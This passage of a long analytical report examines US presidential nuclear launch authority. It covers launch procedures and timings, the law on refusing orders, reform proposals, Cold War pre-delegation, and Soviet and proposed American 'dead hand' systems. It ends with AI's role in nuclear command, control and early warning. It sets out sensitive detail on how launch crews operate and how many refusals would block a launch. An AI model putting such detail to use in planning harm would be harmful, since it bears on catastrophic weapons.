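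Land-based missile crews work in pairs in underground bunkers. They enter the number of the strike plan into a computer, which assigns the missiles their targets. They then unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take a firing key from a safe. A launch there reportedly needs four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers.

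| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Check the president's identity | A few seconds |
| Write and send the order | One or two minutes |
| First land-based missiles launch | As little as two minutes after crews receive the order |
| Submarine missiles launch | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Bombers already on alert come within range | About eight hours |

These times come from Knight-Boyle and Blair, who are not independent sources because Knight-Boyle drew partly on Blair's work. In 2018 Blair thought as many as 400 land-based missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's order, but his later timeline allowed ten minutes.

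### Where someone could object

The president's advisers would have the first and probably the best chance to object, because they would know what was happening before any order went out. They could argue with the president but not block the decision.

The officer in charge of the NMCC could refuse to send the message. General Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that this officer would have a duty to ask questions, bring in other advisers and refuse an illegal order. "I can't imagine that they would just say, 'You got it, boss,'" he said, though he accepted that this was theoretically possible.

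STRATCOM's commander, who has access to the same warning data and knows the options in detail, could also object during the conference. But the NMCC sends the launch order to the crews without going through STRATCOM. A commander who still objected after it was sent would have to issue a termination order, which Blair thought would almost certainly arrive too late.

Launch crews are in a much weaker position to refuse because they have no real basis for judging whether the order is lawful. The message does not explain why the president wants the strike, and a crew in a bunker may not know whether the United States is under attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver told senators in 2017 that the military presumes orders arriving through the chain of command are legal. Crews have to trust that more senior officers have already checked whether the order is lawful.

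Even if one crew refused, it would probably not stop the launch. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch all 50 by turning their keys. To prevent the launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse.

Suppose each officer independently had a one in five chance of refusing, which is surely too high for people who have drilled for this. Both members of a given crew would turn their keys 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and at least two of the five crews would do so about 94 percent of the time. Requiring only two crews makes sense for retaliation, when an attack might have killed some of the others, but it leaves very little room for individual conscience. On a submarine, one refusal among the four people needed could presumably hold up that boat's missiles.

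### What would make an order unlawful

Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but disobeying a lawful one can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime. An officer at the National Military Command Center would need to be fairly sure an order was unlawful before refusing it.

The law of armed conflict sets three main tests. Distinction forbids attacking civilians as such, and proportionality forbids harming them excessively compared with the military gain. Necessity means that the strike must serve a legitimate military purpose and use no more force than that purpose requires.

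Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle an example of how a very large strike might pass the proportionality test in a war. If an option would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones, he said, "that's proportionate", but the president would have to show the lawyer that the strike would have this effect.

That would be difficult, because the strike would have to destroy most of the Russian weapons that threatened those 170 million people, and the evidence that it could do so would come largely from STRATCOM's own damage estimates. The calculation also assumes that Russia would otherwise have attacked. If it would not have, the strike could cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Weaver's example shows that the law does not rule out a strike just because it would kill millions, but that the legal answer depends heavily on a forecast nobody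 could check in time.

If the president picked an option from the black book, lawyers would already have reviewed its targets and weapons. An officer who objected would have to argue that the circumstances made an approved plan unlawful, and could expect the others on the call to assume it was lawful. Blair doubted that the earlier review offered much protection. He wrote that the plans contained more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them inside cities, and that military lawyers had approved them anyway.

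The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a harder case, in which a hostile dictatorship has a few nuclear weapons and is testing a missile that could reach the United States. It has not attacked, the US government has no information that it is preparing to, and Congress has not authorised the use of force. If the president orders a strike to remove the threat, must officers carry it out? Many lawyers would say the strike was not self-defence, but a president could claim that waiting was too dangerous. Blair complained that the generals who promised to refuse illegal orders had never explained whether an order like this would count as illegal. They had also promised nothing about orders that were lawful but terrible.

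Nobody outside the executive branch would have to approve the legal reasoning for a strike beforehand. Military lawyers would almost certainly give their opinion, but the officers who acted on it are not lawyers, and courts could examine the strike only afterwards.

### An order out of the blue and an order in a war

A president who called the NMCC on a quiet day and demanded a nuclear strike would face many questions, and the duty officer would have time to convene the usual advisers. Officers would look for what Kehler called an "entering argument", a crisis that explained why the president was discussing nuclear weapons at all. Feaver told the senators that the president "would require lots of people cooperating with him", as quoted in The Washington Times (2017), and their questions would slow the process. If the order still went out and US forces had not previously gone on higher alert,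 Blair expected submarines to surface to confirm it before firing.

*The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), a commentary published by the think tank CNAS nine days after the Capitol riot, rejects the idea that presidents can use nuclear weapons however they like and rates the risk as relatively low. Blair was much less confident, writing in 2020 that a president who tried to order a strike without good cause could "definitely" succeed, especially with an existing option against an acknowledged adversary such as Russia, China or North Korea.

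Kehler and Blair disagree mostly about how officers would behave, which no president has tested. Kehler knows these officers and has held one of the key posts, so his opinion deserves weight. But he was describing what they ought to do, and the procedure Blair described lets them act within minutes if they don't do it.

A war would remove many of the obstacles. Officers would already have Kehler's entering argument, and the president could more easily claim that a strike was necessary. Weaver said he was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad, but he saw much less protection against one who behaved erratically during a war.

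The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The following month, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* that subordinates were unlikely to stop Donald Trump from using nuclear weapons there. US policy reserves such weapons for "extreme circumstances" in which vital interests are at stake, but Goldsmith noted that this is a nonbinding statement of intent. Trump had already told Congress that the conventional strikes served "vital United States national interests". Goldsmith wrote that most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in that war illegal, but he expected the administration's own lawyers to approve whatever the president wanted. He cited their approval of attacks on boats that the administration linked to drug cartels, when they seemed to accept the White House's account of the facts.

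The boat strikes are fair evidence about the lawyers but weaker evidence about the generals, because the generals would be deciding whether to help start a nuclear war. Trump has also spoken against using nuclear weapons, telling the United Nations in 2025 that "we just can't ever use them", as Dumbacher notes. Even so, in May *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called on officials to act as a check. By November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

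### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice reportedly tried to put themselves between a president and the launch crews. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became alarmed by Nixon's erratic behaviour. In one version, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to check with him before carrying out any military order from Nixon. In another, he told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Goldsmith warns that the historical record "remains contested".

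Officers would have had some reason to listen to Schlesinger, since he was in the ordinary chain of command. But he had no legal power to make a launch order depend on his consent. If Nixon had called the war room, the officer on duty would have had to choose between the president's order and Schlesinger's earlier instruction. Blair thought the intervention may have been prudent but called it a stopgap that set a bad precedent.

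After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if Trump issued a nuclear order. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had raised the question of such orders with him. Milley also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

Milley, who was outside the chain of command, had even less formal power than Schlesinger. He also seems to have asked for less, since he wanted officers to tell him about an order, while Schlesinger reportedly wanted to approve one before anyone obeyed it. As chairman, he would normally have been on the call anyway. If told, he could have argued with the president but not countermanded the order.

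James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, reportedly made similar arrangements during the crisis with North Korea. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20* recounts that he tried to make sure no nuclear order could go out without his knowledge, and that he or another retired general was never far from the president.

These episodes suggest that senior officials would put up some resistance to a president they distrusted. But such resistance is an unreliable safeguard, because it depended on who held office and lower-ranking officers would have had no clear legal basis for joining it. A general who can informally block an unstable president could also block a stable one, which would weaken civilian control of the military.

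### Certification by two officials

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. Senator Chris Murphy said that he and others feared Trump was so volatile that he might order a strike "wildly out of step" with the national interest. All three witnesses urged caution about changing the system (Reif, 2017, *Senate Examines Launch Authority*). One of them, Kehler, warned that "when we come up with fixes, we create other problems", according to The Cipher Brief.

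Five days later, Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed that two officials certify any order for a first strike. The defense secretary would confirm that it came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could delegate this, and the requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Representative Scott Peters introduced a related bill in May 2025 that would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

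The main attraction is that a senior lawyer would judge whether the order was legal, instead of a duty officer who might have only minutes to think about it. Knight-Boyle objects that people could dispute whether an enemy attack was under way, and that unelected officials would gain something close to a veto.

A more serious problem is that the president chooses both officials and can fire them. If Goldsmith is right about the current administration's lawyers, an attorney general might certify almost anything. The reform could then make a bad order easier to carry out, because an officer with doubts would find it harder to refuse once the country's chief law enforcement officer had declared the order lawful. Blair liked the idea but thought it would be a rubber stamp unless the government wrote firm legal guidelines in advance.

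### Approval by Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to decide on first use. Under their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, the president could order a nuclear strike only after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack, or after Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised nuclear use. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* describes the bill but argues that presidential command should not be limited.

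Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in January 2025. Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill in *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025). The Senate version had got no further than referral to the Foreign Relations Committee by March 2026, according to WTFVote's legislative tracking page, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, still listed it among current bills in July. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

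The idea has never come close to passing. In 1972 the Senate rejected a similar amendment by 68 votes to 10. The first Trump-era version attracted 81 supporters in the House, only one of them a Republican, and 13 in the Senate, according to *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (Singh, 2018). Public opinion seems to depend on who is president. *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* (El Baz, 2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans were uneasy with the policy. With Joe Biden in office, the figure was 73 percent among Republicans and 48 percent among Democrats.

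Singh's main legal objection is based on how the Constitution was drafted. The Articles of Confederation had given Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to direct their operations. The drafters of 1787 kept only the rule-making power, which suggests that they meant the president to direct operations. On this view, Congress can refuse to buy a weapon but cannot tell the president when to use one it has paid for. Other scholars read the rule-making power much more broadly, and *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that a law setting out a process for nuclear decisions would be constitutional. A Congressional Research Service lawyer found in 2017 that the question had no clear answer.

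Blair's practical objection is at least as strong. If North Korea seemed certain to launch within the hour, Congress could not debate and vote in time. And if Congress did authorise nuclear use early in a war, the president could still make a terrible decision alone months later.

The Iran war gives another reason for doubt. In September 2026 the House voted for the third time to limit Trump's power to strike Iran, and the earlier votes had not stopped the war, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. Still, if the Markey-Lieu bill became law, an officer at the NMCC would only need to know whether an enemy had launched a nuclear attack or Congress had approved nuclear use, rather than weigh necessity and proportionality. That would be a much easier basis for refusing an order, provided the executive branch accepted the law as valid.

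### A second person's consent

Other reformers would require someone else to agree before the military acted. The Arms Control Association describes one plan under which the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House would all have to agree. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, favours requiring approval from the vice president and the defense secretary, and argues that requiring the president only to consult others would not be enough of a constraint. Singh also prefers a second approval from within the executive branch to any role for Congress. He thinks it would keep US threats credible and spare officers from having to judge whether an order is legal.

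In an attack, the second person might be dead or unreachable, or might disagree with the president until it was too late to respond. Reformers can largely avoid this problem by applying the rule only to first use. They would then need to define first use carefully, because a president who believed an enemy was about to launch would say there was no time to reach the second person.

Choosing who would hold the veto is also difficult. A defense secretary owes the job to the president. The speaker of the House is independent of the president, but giving a member of Congress a role in military command would invite a constitutional challenge. The vice president looks like the best candidate because they are elected, cannot be fired by the president, and already have a football. But vice presidents are usually political allies of the president. Knight-Boyle also doubts that the courts would let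 anyone hold a veto over the commander in chief.

### No first use

The simplest proposal is for the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as China and India have done. Blair supported such a law, partly because a president who broke it could face impeachment, and partly because planners would have to revise their work in ways that made an unprovoked strike harder to order. Singh quotes a legal argument that a complete ban would be constitutionally sounder than a rule requiring permission for each use, because Congress would not be supervising individual military decisions.

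A declaration by the president alone would do much less, because the same president or the next one could withdraw it at any time, even during the conference at which they ordered a strike.

Every administration has rejected no first use, mainly because of its possible effect on allies. Countries such as South Korea rely on the United States to deter attacks that might not be nuclear, including a large invasion or the use of biological weapons. Dumbacher warns that allies want Washington to keep the option of a nuclear response to enemies who inflict extreme damage. If allies lost confidence in US protection, some might build their own nuclear weapons. The policy would then have reduced the risk from the US president but increased the number of other leaders who could start a nuclear war. It is uncertain how many allies would build these weapons, since US conventional forces would still defend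 them and US nuclear weapons would still deter a nuclear attack.

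## Authority given in advance and automatic retaliation

From 1956 until about 1992, at least some US commanders had permission to use nuclear weapons without a new order from the president. Presidents kept their formal authority, because the permission came from them and they could withdraw it. But in some emergencies a commander would have made the decision.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Dwight Eisenhower began pre-delegation because he feared that an order from Washington would come too late. Knight-Boyle explains that the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. On 19 April, he authorised air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers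 attacking US territory.

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for other emergencies, and officials spent the next three years turning them into detailed instructions. Burr (2001) published a declassified version, which covered a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launched at it from a submarine, and major attacks on large US forces abroad. The commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

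Commanders with advance authority to use nuclear weapons could do so only "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor, according to a 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach either one. But the instructions hardly distinguished between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas, so if Soviet tanks had overrun US troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

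Eisenhower worried about this and tightened the wording several times. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict US nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had not shown them to anyone.

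The authority seems to have spread further. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear war plans at the time, wrote that the Pacific commander in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day and had therefore given similar authority to officers below him, whose own links to Hawaii often failed. If Ellsberg was right, an ordinary radio fault could have met one of the main conditions for using the authority.

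McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy about the instructions in January 1961, days after Kennedy took office. Bundy wrote that if the Russians made a major military move and a commander had lost contact with the president, he "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

### The Furtherance orders

By March 1964, when Lyndon Johnson approved a simplified version of the instructions, they had the code name Furtherance. Johnson believed his version was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which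 country was responsible.

Kennedy's revised war plan let a living president spare China, but the Furtherance orders apparently made no exception for China. They also differed from the legal line of succession. According to notes from Johnson's briefing, commanders who could not reach him would turn to the vice president, and then to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The country had no vice president at the time, and the legal successor was the speaker of the House.

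During meetings about Vietnam on 14 October 1968, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously urged him to change the orders. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. Johnson agreed the next day. Commanders could now order a limited nuclear response against the country that had attacked, but would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The released papers do not show what "limited" meant or why the change took so long, and it is unclear whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version.

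### Has pre-delegation ended?

The last known formal advance authority belonged to the commander of NORAD, who could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the United States or Canada after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. It apparently ended in 1992. Submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting control devices to their missiles, but that ability did not give them permission to launch. General Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made it easier to wait for the president.

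Bruce Blair dated the rollback of pre-delegation to about 1993, under Bill Clinton, but in 1998 the Washington Post's sources said some elements survived. When the government released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, the Pentagon apparently insisted on withholding passages because they related to war plans still in effect. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation survived in some form or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

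Kehler's account is good evidence that commanders no longer have the broad authority they had in the 1950s. It is weaker evidence about the most extreme case, in which nobody can find a living successor, because the government has successfully hidden such arrangements before. In 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress he had "serious doubt" that Eisenhower had ever delegated his authority. The government did not confirm until 1998 that Eisenhower had done so.

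### The fear of a decapitating attack

The other main reason for pre-delegation remained after communications improved. In a decapitating attack, an enemy would kill the president and cut the links to the forces, and might escape retaliation even if hundreds of US weapons survived. The law provides a line of successors, but many of them work in Washington and could die in the same attack. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, pointed out in 1981 that most of the successors knew almost nothing about nuclear command.

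If an enemy knows that commanders can retaliate without the president, it has less to gain from killing the president. But Eisenhower kept his instructions secret, so they could do little to deter anyone. Ellsberg found this secrecy hard to understand.

Soviet leaders had the same fear and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then use radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Some other accounts omit the officer and describe an automatic launch. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works.

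### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can change course, were leaving less time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, about as long as a president is supposed to have just to decide. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces.

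Lowther and McGiffin also listed three other ways to deal with the shortage of time. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or put missiles near its adversaries so that they would have as little time as Washington and might agree to arms control. They wrote that their main concern was not which course the country took, and that AI was "no panacea".

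*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) explained the president's part more fully. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president during an attack of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, the system would match the incoming strike to one of the scenarios and authorise the chosen response without asking the president. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy it was on.

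Lowther and McGiffin say this would avoid giving AI the authority to decide. That fairly describes manual mode, but not automatic mode, in which software would judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled. A person would step in only if the algorithms disagreed.

The table sets their automatic mode beside the ordinary US procedure and pre-delegation.

| Arrangement | Who decides to strike | When | On what information |
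|---|---|---|---|
| Attack option awaiting an order | The president | During the crisis | Warning reports and advice available that day |
| Pre-delegation to a commander | The commander, within limits the president set | The president sets the limits beforehand; the commander decides during the crisis | What the commander can see and hear, including whether the president can be reached |
| Machine that acts on set conditions | The president, by choosing the conditions and responses and switching the machine on | Before the attack; nobody decides again unless the machine allows an override | Forecasts when the president chooses; sensor data when the machine acts |

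The president keeps formal authority under every arrangement in the table, but has much less practical control over a strike that a commander or a machine starts. A commander with permission to strike can still decide not to, but a machine can be held back only if its designers build in a way to stop it. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter combined automation with pre-delegation, because sensors triggered the transfer of authority to an officer, who then decided whether to launch.

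### Objections to automatic retaliation

A false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the report to his superiors. A system in automatic mode might have had no one to make that judgment.

Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and acting only if they all agree. This would catch many faults in the algorithms, but not faults in the data they share. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 tries. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion tries. But if one in 100 of those errors comes from bad data that makes all three wrong, they will be wrong together about once in 100,000 tries,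 or 10,000 times as often. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 was bad data of this kind, since its designers had made it look real.

Schwartz and Horowitz summarise other objections. Engineers have no data from real nuclear wars on which to train a system, and machine-learning programs can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. An enemy or a terrorist group might hack the system. Computers also act so fast that people may not have time to correct them, and a nuclear strike cannot be undone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

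Lowther and McGiffin reply that the existing warning system collects plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. They are probably right about that task, but recognising a launch does not reveal why the enemy fired or whether it intends to stop. A president might want to know both before choosing a response.

Choosing a response in peacetime would give the president days to think instead of minutes. But a response chosen in advance can fit the event badly, as the Furtherance orders show. Several presidents or their advisers had reviewed these instructions, yet until 1968 the orders still called for attacking China in response to a Soviet accident. Commanders might have refused to carry out that attack, but automating it would have removed that check.

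The United States also probably does not need the system. O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) replied that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on forces that can survive a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming warheads either. It would save those people only by deterring the attack, and submarines could also do that if someone could still send them an order. Communications that can survive an attack would therefore address much of the fear of decapitation without giving a machine the power to launch.

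### Are automated threats more believable?

A country might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer can be programmed to carry it out anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a leader who switches on such a system to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

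They tested the idea in Britain with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin controls the launch, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

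Each member of the public saw only one version, but the 117 members of Parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups.

| Sample | Effect of automation on belief that Russia would strike | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change |
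| 117 MPs, October 2024 | None; about 39% in both versions | Down about 9 points |

In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. People also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely under automation, but MPs saw no significant difference. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which may be why automation had a less clear effect on people's willingness to defy him.

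The MPs' answers fit the theory poorly. It predicted that automation would make them back down because a strike would seem more likely. They did become more cautious, but they did not think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Seeing the two versions together may also have led some MPs to treat them differently.

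An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compared both threats with a vaguer one that did not mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more credible and more effective. But compared with the vague threat, the automated one also made the public more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so a country that used it might later face a better-armed opponent.

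In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz returned to their experiments. They contrasted the defensive purpose of Dead Hand, and of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, with the use of automation to protect a conquest. They wrote that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", but this simplifies their results, because MPs did not find the threats more credible. Their warning that leaders may be tempted to automate is still reasonable. The experiments do not show that an American dead hand would deter an attack on the United States, because they tested a Russian threat during an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz also told all respondents that the system was real, which a government would find much harder to prove to an enemy.

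### What players did when their command system was vulnerable

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, and her colleagues ran a wargame that tested how people respond when they might lose control of their nuclear forces. Over two years, 580 people played in 115 groups, and each group acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute. More than half of the players were senior professionals, and about 16 percent had nuclear expertise.

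The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the team from launching, the team had such a weapon, both sides had one, or neither did. Each team planned its response to a local uprising backed by the enemy. Most then faced a second scenario, in which the enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their weapons before they lost them. No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21 percent of those that were not vulnerable launched a nuclear attack, compared with 11 percent of those that were.

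Many vulnerable teams chose to delegate launch authority or automate it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy it had done this. Under that plan, a cyberattack that killed nobody could have led to nuclear war, much as a conventional attack could have under the Furtherance orders before 1968.

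The published results do not include the number of teams that delegated authority or automated retaliation, so they show that the idea appeals to people under pressure but not how often a real government would adopt it. The researchers also made the weakness more severe than it would probably be in a well-built command system. They recommend adding communication routes and relying less on central hubs, so that an attacker could not be confident of cutting a president off from the forces.

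## Where AI is used in nuclear command and what the rules require

STRATCOM already uses AI, but its commanders have described the uses in very general terms. Admiral Correll said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Correll spoke of analysing and interpreting "vast data streams", which could describe tasks as different as sorting satellite images and scheduling repairs.

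The Pentagon divides nuclear command into five functions, which makes it easier to see where AI might fit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Nuclear Matters Handbook, lists them as situation monitoring (knowing what is happening), planning (preparing options), decision-making (choosing one), force direction (sending the order) and force management (keeping the forces ready). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 13-550* names the same five and traces them to a secret instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

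### What counts as AI

Older command systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, such as an instruction to flag any heat source above a certain brightness. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples. Engineers might train it on thousands of recorded launches and harmless flashes without specifying how the two differ. A large language model is machine-learning software trained on huge amounts of text. It can summarise a warning report or draft a strike option, but its output can contain factual errors worded as confidently as the rest.

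People who say that nuclear command already uses AI may mean only automation and basic AI. These had been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, according to Rautenbach's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022). *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, makes the same point but warns that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, brings a "significantly different and larger set of challenges".

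One of those challenges is finding out why a system made an error. Engineers eventually traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a single computer chip. If a trained model mistook a harmless flash for a missile, engineers might learn only that the flash was unlike anything in its training data.

### Monitoring the situation

Officers watch automated displays of missile, air and space events and confirm what they see by calling the sensor sites. NORAD's commander then judges whether the data is valid. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing technology as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the incoming data.

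New satellites will give those people more data to interpret. The Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking in fiscal 2026 and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon eventually wants a larger network of satellites in low and medium orbits.

Officials are looking to machine learning to handle the data. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

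Agahi also describes uses that have only been proposed. One is to compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. The warning system already did this in 1980, though machine learning might do it better. Another is to look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. This alone would not have caught the false alarms of November 1979 or June 1980, which came from computers rather than sensors.

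A riskier use of AI would come before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reported in June 2026 that the military is increasingly building AI into systems for predicting a nuclear launch and finding ways to prevent one, which could include cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers. Military officials call such operations "left of launch", meaning before launch on a timeline. The heads of the army and navy used the phrase in a 2014 memo on missile defence, but the claim about AI is the magazine's interpretation of contracts, government documents and commanders' statements.

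A predicted launch would be much harder to check than a real one. Satellites and radars can both confirm that a missile is in flight. Several sources might all show that a launcher had moved or that crews were loading fuel, but none could confirm that an enemy leader had decided to fire. If the United States attacked the launcher because of a wrong prediction, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

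### Planning

Planners already rely on computers to match weapons with targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's engineering models of targets range from simple calculations to detailed simulations, but people choose the equations in all of them and can inspect those equations.

Officials have been vaguer about newer planning software. In October 2024 General Cotton, Correll's predecessor, spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", as Kimball quotes him. He could have meant a tool that combines both kinds of weapon in one strike option, or just a shared database.

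The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, makes a stronger claim. It lists targeting and decision support among the areas AI is already moving into "across the nuclear enterprise". Its examples, however, come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

Those wars are still a useful guide to what planners might want. According to Agahi, US forces in Iran used AI to analyse intelligence and find potential targets, which greatly shortened the work. Agahi also cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on such assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

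A nuclear option prepared in peacetime would go through much more review than a target in a fast air campaign. Adaptive planning, in which STRATCOM would build a new option during a crisis, is closer to the Iranian case. Software that proposed targets and aim points could save hours, but planners and lawyers would have little time to find its mistakes.

### Decision-making

As far as officials have disclosed, the nuclear decision conference is still a group of people talking on secure lines. The handbook lists plans to "advance decision support technology" among the government's goals for modernising NC3. The phrase is broad enough to cover both a clearer map and a program that ranks strike options. Cotton's promise to speed up human decisions with AI is almost as broad.

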